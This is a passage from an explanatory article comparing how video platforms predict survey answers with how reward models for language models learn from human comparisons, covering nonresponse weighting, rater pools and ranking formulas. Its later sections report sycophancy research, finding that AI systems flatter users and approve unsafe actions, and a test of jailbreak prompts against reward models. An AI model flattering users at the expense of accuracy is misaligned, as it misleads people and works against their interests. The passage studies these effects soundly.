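Meta reused even more of its existing training. Its survey predictor for Facebook Reels, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, along with some information about behaviour, content and interests. Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day. If the main model supplied 50 predictions, a simple layer on top would need about 50 weights. A few thousand answers might be enough to set those weights, but would be far too few to learn about millions of videos from scratch.

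UTIS had a precision of 63.2%, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules. Recall, the share of true matches that the system marks, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

These gains are large, but the old rules were a weak baseline. Together with the accuracy figures, 59.5% for the rules and 71.5% for UTIS, the gains imply that about 39% of the answers in the test counted as a match. A program that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules. UTIS was clearly more accurate than both, although more than a third of the videos it marked as matches were not matches.

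In an abstract from the *Wednesday Poster Session* at ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, Lv, Hogg and colleagues, who built UTIS, attribute the weakness of such rules to a feedback loop. The rules grouped content into clusters and inferred a user's interests from past engagement with each cluster, but people can only engage with what the system shows them. Someone who was shown many cooking videos has probably watched a few. The rules would count this as an interest in cooking, and the system would show them more cooking videos. A survey can interrupt the loop because a viewer can answer that a video she finished did not match her interests. UTIS probably does not escape the loop entirely, because many of its inputs come from a model trained on the same engagement records.

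Meta tested UTIS on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention but gives no figure. It does not report the length of the test or any margins of error.

Meta's changes in survey ratings are several times larger than Google's, but this does not show that Meta's method is better. Google asked how satisfying an item was, while Meta asked how well it matched the viewer's interests. Google also changed only one source of candidates, whereas Meta has used UTIS in the final ranking too. Kuaishou's results were closer to Google's. Li and colleagues report that in two seven-day tests of Kuaishou's own method, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%.

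### Training on predicted answers

An imputed answer can also serve as a label for training another model. Meta uses UTIS's predictions as labels to train some of the models that find candidate videos.

In *SAQRec*, Zhang and colleagues extended this idea by first training a satisfaction model on real survey answers, with a correction for who receives and answers surveys. The model used user and item embeddings from an existing recommender, which stayed fixed during training. It then predicted an answer for each of the 6.48 million interactions, about 100 predictions for each real answer. The main recommender learned to predict both these predicted answers and the user's clicks.

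When Zhang and colleagues removed the predicted labels from the main recommender's training, its score on a standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.533 to 0.525. In this test, the recommender had to pick out a video the user had clicked from among 99 random ones the user had not interacted with. The drop is therefore evidence that predicted satisfaction helps predict clicks, but click prediction is a strange way to judge a method meant to correct for clicks on unsatisfying videos. More relevant evidence comes from a seven-day A/B test, in which watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback both rose.

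Predicted labels repeat the patterns that the satisfaction model found in the real answers, including its mistakes, so a hundred predicted labels are not equivalent to a hundred people's opinions. If the model wrongly learned that people dislike long videos, that mistake would affect the label of every long video, and adding more predicted labels would not average it out. Later in training, Zhang and colleagues also mixed the main recommender's own predictions into the labels, because they expected the recommender to become more accurate than the satisfaction model. This could refine the labels, but it could also reinforce the recommender's existing mistakes.

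### How much comparison data language models use

Developers train reward models on datasets about as large as the survey datasets, or larger. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. A public dataset from Anthropic, which Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO, has about 170,000 comparisons between replies in conversations. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models. Many leading developers do not publish such figures, so these examples may not be typical of more recent models.

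Comparison data and survey answers are scarce for different reasons. Labellers are paid to keep answering, so the developer's budget limits how many comparisons it can collect. OpenAI's roughly 40 labellers would have ranked replies to more than 800 prompts each, on average, whereas the users in *SAQRec*'s data gave about six answers each in a week. The developer can also spend its budget on the prompts where more comparisons would most improve the reward model. A platform can choose which videos to ask about, but it cannot hire someone else to report whether a particular viewer enjoyed an evening of videos.

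A reward model that pools everyone's judgements, as InstructGPT's did, also has less to learn about people than a survey predictor, which has to account for differences between millions of users. Most of those users have given few answers or none.

### What pretraining contributes

The reward model can learn from relatively few comparisons because it starts as a language model that can already read. Even a million comparisons would be far too few to teach a network to read. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, before OpenAI collected any of InstructGPT's comparisons.

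A model with this training already has some internal representation of the difference between a question and an explanation, and between simple and difficult vocabulary. When a labeller prefers the short account of the moon landing, the reward model only has to learn that people who make such a request prefer an explanation. Survey predictors use engagement data in a similar way. This large, easily collected dataset trains most of the network, and the scarce survey answers adapt it.

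Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Within the range they tested, a developer could therefore gain more by doubling the size of the pretrained model than by collecting twice as many human judgements. The experiment does not separate the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of size.

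The two fields differ in how much of a model they let the scarce answers change. Google and *SAQRec* did not let survey data alter the representations learned from engagement. OpenAI trained the whole reward model on comparisons. It could do so because the reward model is a separate copy, so changes to it do not directly alter the model that writes the replies. In Google's recommender, by contrast, the imputation head and the policy share most of their parameters.

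Survey predictors and reward models also start from representations of different quality. Developers introduce surveys because engagement is a flawed guide to satisfaction, yet the survey predictor starts from representations shaped by engagement. These may omit distinctions that matter to satisfaction but have little effect on behaviour. A reward model starts from pretraining on text, which does not try to measure approval but has other flaws, such as errors and prejudices in the text. Pretraining probably preserves more of the detail in a reply that a labeller might care about, although none of the experiments described here compares the two directly.

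### Labels written by AI

In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google found that a language model's preferences worked about as well as human ones for training a summarization model. They trained one model on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither 73% of the time, and the second model's 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

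An AI labeller can also judge new replies quickly enough to be used during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), which Li and colleagues discuss, uses a language model to compare pairs of replies that the policy has just written. This removes one limit of standard DPO, which learns only from a fixed set of pairs. Hiring people to judge every new batch would be much slower and more expensive.

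AI-written labels resemble imputed survey answers in that a model supplies a judgement that no person made, but their errors have different origins. An imputation model learns from the survey, so its predictions reflect how respondents answered. An AI labeller relies on its own training and on written instructions about what makes a good reply. If it tends to rate long replies higher, collecting more human comparisons will not correct this unless someone uses them to check or retrain the labeller. The reward model is a closer counterpart to Google's imputation network, since both learn from human answers and predict the missing ones.

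Some recommender systems also use AI labels, but in a more limited role. Long, Wang and colleagues, also at ACM RecSys, describe using language models to label subtle qualities of short videos, such as their "vibe". The models produced better labels than human raters, and recommendations that used these labels increased satisfied consumption in A/B tests. These labels describe the video, not how satisfied a particular viewer was with it. A language model can judge that a video is calm, but the facts that determine whether it suits a particular viewer tonight may not be in any data. AI labellers have a more realistic task in language-model training, where the usual aim is a pooled judgement of which reply is better.

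### Unseen videos and unseen replies

How closely the two problems match depends partly on what the predictor has to score. Google's imputation network had a relatively easy task during training because it scored only items that the user had already consumed. Its accuracy improved considerably when its inputs included the time the user had spent on them. In effect, it was estimating what users thought of a video partly from how they had behaved while watching it.

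A predictor used in ranking lacks this advantage because it must score videos before the user sees them. Meta's UTIS therefore takes predictions of the user's behaviour as input instead of the behaviour itself. The main model makes those predictions partly from the behaviour of other people, who have usually watched the video already. This matters because most videos have no survey answers at all, as the *SAQRec* data shows.

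A reward model, by contrast, scores replies that the language model has just written during training and that no one has read. GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, whereas *SAQRec*'s data has 3.7 billion user-video pairs. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to sample evenly. A reward model has to score a new reply from its text alone, by its resemblance to replies that people have compared.

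A newly uploaded video is a platform's closest equivalent to a practice reply in a language model's training, because it has no engagement record yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and the ACM RecSys session includes work on it from several companies. The problem is temporary for a video, because the platform shows it to some users and soon has data on how they react. But a practice reply usually disappears after it is scored, without anyone having read it, so a mistaken score can go unnoticed.

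The language model also changes as it trains, and its new replies may look less and less like the ones people compared. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using replies from the latest versions of Llama 2's chat models, and retrained the reward model before the next round.

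## Whose answers the model learns

The people whose answers train a survey predictor or a reward model may not resemble the people the system serves. Even if they do, they will disagree with one another, so the developer has to combine their differing answers into something a model can learn, and may do it badly.

### Who answers a survey

Suppose a platform shows a survey to 10,000 viewers, half of whom are satisfied. Satisfied viewers answer 4% of the time and dissatisfied viewers 1% of the time. The platform receives 200 answers from satisfied viewers and 50 from dissatisfied ones, so the survey shows 80% satisfaction when the true figure is 50%. This is nonresponse bias, an error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Surveying a million viewers would bring in 25,000 answers and still show 80%.

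If the error were the same for every video, the platform could still rank videos in the right order, but the ranking can be wrong when the error varies. Suppose a documentary also satisfies half its viewers, but its dissatisfied viewers answer as often as its satisfied ones. The survey will show 50% satisfaction for the documentary and 80% for the first video, so a predictor trained on the answers will score the first video higher even though both satisfy the same share of viewers.

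Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found signs of this on a large Google platform. Response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher. An unanswered survey has no score, so the comparison presumably uses averages for groups of surveys. This is good evidence that response rates and satisfaction are correlated, but it cannot show how the users who didn't respond would have answered.

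*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that an A/B test does not remove the problem, because people in both groups still choose whether to answer. If a redesign left actual satisfaction at 50% but made dissatisfied viewers half as likely to respond, the survey would get 200 satisfied answers and 25 dissatisfied ones, instead of 200 and 50. Measured satisfaction would rise from 80% to 89%.

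### Correcting for silence

The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting. A person's propensity is their probability of answering, and each answer receives a weight of one divided by that probability. An answer from someone with a 4% chance of responding therefore counts for 25 people, and one from someone with a 1% chance counts for 100. In training, the developer multiplies the predictor's loss for each answer by its weight:

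weighted loss = sum over answers of loss(x, y) / q(x, y)

Here q(x, y) is the estimated probability that user x will answer a survey about item y.

The method works if the chance of answering depends on something the platform can see. Suppose half of the 10,000 viewers use phones and half use televisions. Phone users answer 4% of surveys, and 80% of them are satisfied. Television users answer 1%, and 20% of them are satisfied. The platform hears from 200 phone users, 160 of them satisfied, and 50 television users, 10 of them satisfied. The raw result is 170 out of 250, or 68%. With the weights, the 160 satisfied phone users represent 4,000 viewers and the 10 satisfied television users represent 1,000. That makes 5,000 satisfied viewers out of 10,000, which is the correct figure of 50%.

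The first example has no such clue. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look the same in the platform's records, the platform can only estimate that everyone has a 2.5% chance of answering. Every answer then gets a weight of 40, and the survey still shows 80%. To calculate the right weights, the platform would need to know how satisfied the silent viewers were, which is what it was trying to find out.

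The answers alone are not enough to determine what share of viewers were satisfied. The same 250 answers would arise if 80% of viewers were satisfied and everyone answered at the same rate, or if 20% were satisfied and answered 10% of the time while the rest answered about 0.6% of the time. In the second case, whether viewers answer depends on what their answer would be, and statisticians call such data missing not at random.

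Many real cases probably fall between the two examples. If people who abandon a video are both less satisfied and less likely to answer, weights based on viewing time will remove part of the bias. The remaining bias depends on differences the platform did not record.

### What Google and TikTok found

Christakopoulou and colleagues built weighting into a survey predictor with two branches. One branch learned from the answers to predict how satisfied a user would be. The other learned from every survey shown, answered or not, to predict whether the user would respond. Both used the same representations of the user, item and context, and the second branch supplied the weights for the first.

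The response branch was hard to train because there were about 49 unanswered surveys for each answered one. The engineers discarded most of the unanswered surveys so that it trained on equal numbers of each, then adjusted its predictions to match the true response rate. This helped it learn faster and more accurately. The engineers also limited how large or small a weight could be, since an answer with a predicted probability of 0.1% would otherwise count 1,000 times. The limits, set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates, make training more stable but leave some bias uncorrected.

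In tests on recorded answers, weighting reduced the error for users and items with low predicted response rates and did not increase it for the others. The engineers then ran an A/B test, dividing users into random groups and sorting the groups by response rate. Unsatisfying engagement fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in those with the highest. Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the overall fall as significant but do not give its size.

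These results support weighting as a way to serve people who seldom answer, but they are weaker evidence that it removes the bias. The recorded answers used for testing all came from people who responded. Christakopoulou and colleagues also describe their data as missing not at random, yet their weights depend only on recorded features, so the method cannot correct for an influence that those features miss.

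TikTok applied the same idea to surveys about unwelcome videos. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys, one on whether the user liked a video and another on whether it was appropriate for the platform. Users who object can select a reason, such as sexual content. A separate model estimates who will respond, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before.

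The table shows how weighting affects AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the answer in question higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns cover the quarter of cases predicted to be least likely to get an answer.

| What the model predicts | All, unweighted | All, weighted | Least likely to answer, unweighted | Least likely to answer, weighted |
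|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the video | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 0.855 |
| Reports sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.867 |
| Finds it inappropriate | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.672 | 0.697 |

The gains are largest among reluctant respondents, but these people supply the fewest answers, so the last two columns are the least certain. In A/B tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. When TikTok also weighted the answers used to measure the result, the share reporting sexual content fell by 3.9%. That larger figure relies on the same estimates of who will answer, so it is not an independent check.

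Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments suggests that some of the benefit can come more simply, from letting the predictor make more use of the user's language, region and device. Adding a component that does this raised the AUC for disliked videos from 0.742 to 0.772 without any weighting, and weighting then added only 0.0002. It helped slightly more in a test of whether the predictions matched each user's likes, shares and favourites, raising the score from 0.712 to 0.717. Weighting may matter less once a predictor can tell different kinds of user apart.

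TikTok's researchers also acknowledge that some people answer surveys at random. Weighting could make this worse, because a careless answer from someone who rarely responds gets a large weight.

Christakopoulou and colleagues note that the ideal remedy would be to make everyone respond. A platform cannot do that, but it could come closer by paying a random sample of users to respond. Developers of language models already pay most of the people who compare replies, which largely prevents nonresponse once they are hired. Selection happens earlier, when people decide whether to apply and the developer decides whom to accept.

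### Who rates a language model's replies

Preference data comes from hired workers, volunteers, and users who vote or press a button, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building such a dataset to running a survey, because a narrow choice of raters can bias the models trained on the data.

Hired pools can be very small. For *WebGPT* (2021), in which OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, 56 contractors supplied the data, and the five most active supplied about half of it. The contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. The only demographic figures for InstructGPT come from a voluntary, anonymous survey answered by 19 labellers, of whom about 53% were Southeast Asian, 17% were American and 75% were under 35. Later reports can be vaguer, as *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers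 disclose, points out. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not make clear whether these included preference data.

A large group of volunteers can still be unrepresentative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages. Of these contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26.

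Hired raters also follow the developer's instructions, so their choices reflect the developer's priorities as well as their own. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for their ability to spot harmful replies. It told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller comparing the same two replies could therefore prefer one in training and the other in evaluation, even if her own opinion of them stayed the same.

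Agreement between raters is hard to interpret. In WebGPT, labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people outside its training data. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had learned from. The small drop shows that the reward models had not just memorized individual tastes. But all the labellers were recruited in the same way and worked for the same company, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

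There is some evidence that the rater pool influences the finished model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites research by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-trained models were closer to those of the demographic groups the company's raters came from. This is a correlation, and other parts of training could contribute to it.

### Recruiting a wider public

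In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who preferred which replies. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models about subjects that included their values and controversial issues. The participants scored each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a good reply. The US and UK samples roughly matched census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but the dataset as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all the participants spoke English.

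Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whom they asked. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. They also simulated panels of different people choosing one model for everybody. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. The choices of a panel of 100 white Americans suited the US population as a whole better than those of a representative panel of 100, but left non-white people worse off. Average satisfaction can therefore hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of producing a participant's first choice among the replies shown.

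Later work has found large differences by age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, and adjusted the results to match census data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Petrova and colleagues argue that public leaderboards miss such differences because their voters are anonymous and self-selected. They work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in that argument. The differences by age are, however, in the data they published.

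Demographic differences do not appear in every task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a range of situations. The demographic groups recorded chose actions that showed a particular trait at similar rates. A wider pool of raters may therefore matter most for subjects on which groups differ, and many of PRISM's subjects were chosen for that reason.

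A developer with an unrepresentative pool of raters can also reweight it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which select members by a lottery with demographic quotas. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 50 people over 60, and a panel of 100 must include 20 of them. Each rater over 60 has a 40% chance of selection, and each of the others has about an 8% chance. The developer can train only on the panel's preferences, or keep everyone's and weight each rater by their chance of selection. The second option resembles a platform's correction for nonresponse, since both give more weight to underrepresented people.

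Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PRISM data and compared their behaviour with 75 principles drawn up by a representative US panel. Training on a panel of 145 people worked best, followed by weighting everyone's data, then using the data unchanged. The gains grew with model size. The 145 people matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age and religion, but some lived in other countries. As with surveys, matching visible characteristics cannot correct for differences within a group, such as between older people who sign up for online rating work and older people who do not.

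What the model learns depends on which replies raters see as well as on who the raters are. Some people who ask for comfort after a death want a religious reply and others a secular one, but a rater who sees four secular replies cannot express a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred replies to express. The English replies of 21 language models covered only 41% of those preferences. Only 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values.

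When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four replies reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Earlier datasets usually had one judgement per prompt, which makes it hard to tell a divided public from a single unusual rater.

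### One score for everyone

A survey predictor can predict five stars for one user and two for another, but a standard reward model has to give a reply the same score for everybody.

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers always prefer short replies and the other 40 always prefer detailed ones. The short reply wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 between the two replies' scores, since σ(0.41) is 0.6. It would learn the same gap if all 100 labellers were nearly indifferent and each chose the short reply six times in ten. But giving everyone the same kind of reply would displease at least 40 labellers in the first case and hardly any in the second.

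Reinforcement learning can then turn the modest gap into a near certainty. If the reference model writes both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the short reply 98% of the time, so the 40 people who wanted detail almost never get it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites research making the related point that training on merged labels rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether people largely agree or are deeply divided.

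### What pooled comparisons add up to

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which rule this kind of training follows when it merges preferences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

They proved that the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats another reply. The name comes from a voting method in which candidates earn points for each rival a voter places below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score. Under those conditions, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts as many wins for each reply as the reply actually had, apart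 from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

Five labellers might rank a secular, a mixed and a religious reply to a grieving user. Three might prefer them in that order, while the other two prefer the mixed reply, then the religious one, then the secular one.

| Reply | Wins against secular | Wins against mixed | Wins against religious | Average |
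|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the secular reply to each of the others. The mixed reply may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the religious reply were left out of the comparison, the secular reply would beat the mixed one by three to two and get the higher score. So the choice of candidate replies can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes.

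Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth +1.2 on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

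Numerical ratings could avoid this mistake, because a model trained with a squared-error loss learns the average rating. But the ratings would have to measure the strength of people's preferences on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Pooling is not always harmful. If hidden context affects all replies in the same random way, the reward model will usually rank them by their average value. Giving little weight to intense preferences can also keep a small group with extreme views from dominating the result.

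A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. In the example of the grieving user, the three labellers who want the secular reply could pretend to like the mixed one least. The mixed reply's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the secular reply would win with 60%. Hired labellers have little reason to do this, but users who want to steer a public chatbot might. The theorem shows that the incentive exists, not that anyone has acted on it.

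### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range indicates that something hidden affects people's judgements. They tested this on Anthropic's public comparison data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison has no information about which instruction a rater had followed.

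The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot. A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. Training only on harmlessness reduced this to 3.7%, but the model was then no better than chance at recognizing helpful replies to ordinary requests. With training on both, the figure was 25.1%.

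One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% by scoring each reply at the low end of its range, which penalized replies that raters using either standard might strongly object to. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. With the middle of the range instead, the harmful reply won 32.1% of the time, more often than with the standard model, so the improvement came from caution about disputed replies. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the figures only describe how the models scored replies.

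### A different reward for each user

Caution works when one side of a disagreement is concerned with safety, but it does not help when one user wants short replies and another wants long ones. In that case, a developer can add a written profile of the user or a record of their past choices to the reward model's inputs. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and the reward model becomes more like a survey predictor.

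A personalized reward model, like the survey predictor, has few answers from each person to learn from. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, far more than an ordinary user is likely to provide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models with and without a user profile and found that whether the profile helped depended on the language model they were built from.

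The main objection is that a personalized reward model may learn to favour answers that tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and he rates warm encouragement above a warning about the risk. Labellers with no stake in the plan might well prefer the warning. A reward model trained on his ratings would score encouragement higher, and a chatbot trained with that reward model would give him more of it.

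*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the best-documented problem in this area as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Research reviewed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Much of this evidence concerns AI assistants in general, so it suggests that pooling people's judgements is not enough to prevent sycophancy, but it does not show how much personalized rewards would add to it.

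A developer could adjust the reward to each user's preferences on length and tone but not on facts. PRISM's participants might accept that division. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies between 86 and 89 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, and those ratings varied widely. The line would be hard to draw, because a reply to the restaurant question can state every fact correctly and still flatter the man through its emphasis.

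## Combining predicted answers with other objectives

Platforms and chatbot developers rarely optimize a predicted rating alone. Ratings do not reflect problems that the rater does not notice or mind, so YouTube lets other considerations override a viewer's enjoyment of a flat-Earth video. Predicted ratings are also based on few answers, whereas engagement data is plentiful. Platforms also have a commercial interest in whether people stay and return.

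Chatbot developers face a similar problem, because a single score can hide a failure. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness can still give a harmful reply the higher score. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each quality, but they then need a rule for combining the scores.

### Adding and multiplying

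A ranking formula combines a platform's predictions about an item into a single score that determines the item's place in the list. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that describe such a sum, with separate weights for the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and for the expected playing time.

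Suppose a platform predicts only how many minutes a video will hold a user, m, and the probability that the user will be satisfied, s. It could combine them in either of these ways:

additive score = m + w × s

multiplicative score = m × s

If a platform predicts that a user would watch video A for 10 minutes with satisfaction of 0.55, and video B for 6 minutes with satisfaction of 0.95, the ranking depends on how it combines the two predictions. Multiplying minutes by satisfaction gives A 5.5 and B 5.7, so B comes first. Adding them, with a weight w on satisfaction, gives A 10 + 0.55w and B 6 + 0.95w. B's lead of 0.4 in satisfaction then outweighs A's lead of 4 minutes only if w exceeds 10. At exactly 10, the platform treats an extra 0.1 in predicted satisfaction as worth one minute of viewing.

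Multiplying satisfaction, s, by viewing time, m, also sets a trade-off between them, though implicitly. A plain product gives a 10% rise in satisfaction the same value as a 10% rise in viewing time. Engineers can change this by raising s to a power k, and B then comes first only if k is above about 0.93. The logarithm of this product is log m + k log s, which is another weighted sum.

The two formulas differ most when predicted satisfaction is low. A video with no chance of satisfying the user gets a product of zero, however long they would watch it, whereas in a sum, enough viewing time can make up for any shortfall in satisfaction. Viewing time can also make up for low satisfaction in a product, provided satisfaction is above zero. A third video that the user would watch for 20 minutes, with satisfaction of 0.3, would score 6 and beat both A and B. Google's recommender avoided this by adding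 a cut-off to its product.

The formulas also respond differently to errors in the predictor. If it overestimated satisfaction by 0.05 for every video, the sum would still rank them in the same order, but the products for A and B would tie at 6. If it instead halved every prediction, the products would keep their order, but B would rank first under addition only with a satisfaction weight above 20. A platform that retrains its predictor may therefore have to reset its weights, even if the new predictor is more accurate.

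### How platforms choose the weights

Milli and colleagues report that employees usually set the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Their choices can have serious side effects. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of an ordinary like. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

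To find out what the best weights would be, Milli and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a platform ranks two items for one user. The model measures how faithful each signal is to the user's considered opinion, meaning how much higher the signal tends to be for the better item. It also measures how noisy the platform's prediction of the signal is. If the makers of the items do not try to influence the signals, the best weights follow a simple rule:

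weight on a signal ∝ faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose predicted satisfaction is 0.3 higher for the better item on average, with an error variance of 0.09, while the predicted chance of a like is only 0.1 higher, with an error variance of 0.01. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 3.3 for satisfaction and 10 for the like, so the like should get three times the weight, although satisfaction is the more faithful signal. Survey predictions are likely to be similarly noisy when answers are scarce. More answers would reduce the error and justify a larger weight.

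Milli and colleagues also applied the rule to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Weights that accounted for the noise gave users more value, as the researchers defined it, than weights that ignored the noise. The weights that accounted for noise also reduced misinformation, which the rule did not target. The theory assumes that errors in different signals are independent, which is doubtful on a platform where one large model makes most of the predictions.

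Fixed weights are also the same for every user. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025), engineers at Kuaishou report that new users express satisfaction by following a creator about 135% more often than the most active users do, so a single weight on follows cannot suit both groups.

The engineers replaced Kuaishou's hand-designed formula with a model that learns to rank a user's candidate videos. Part of its training uses pairs of videos, with the same loss that reward models use. These pairs train it to rank videos that drew several kinds of positive reaction above those that drew only one kind, and videos that drew one kind above those that drew none. The new ranker increased time in the app by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of users' continued activity by 0.196%. The ranking still depended on human judgement,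 because the engineers had to decide that more kinds of reaction meant more satisfaction.

### A survey question about coming back

Meta has tried choosing a survey question by how well its answers predict whether people return. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely".

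They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they separately asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time (76,263 answers) and how well it matched their interests (58,872). The surveys appeared after randomly chosen recommendations, including videos people had skipped.

The researchers corrected for nonresponse with propensity weights that made respondents resemble the wider group in age, region, activity and time on the platform, and they trimmed extreme values.

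The researchers then tested whether a user's answer helped predict if they would come back the next day. The baseline model used the user's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, details of the content, and the user's reactions to it. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83% and AUC, which measures how well the model distinguishes users who return from those who don't, from 0.830 to 0.860. For users with little recorded activity, AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.700. When the model used the answer about time instead, AUC was 0.828, and with the answer about interests it was 0.838. Neither differed significantly from the baseline.

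To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the answer. They counted "Likely" and "Very likely" as positive, counted the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral ones. The prediction p then adjusts the video's existing score:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost, α.
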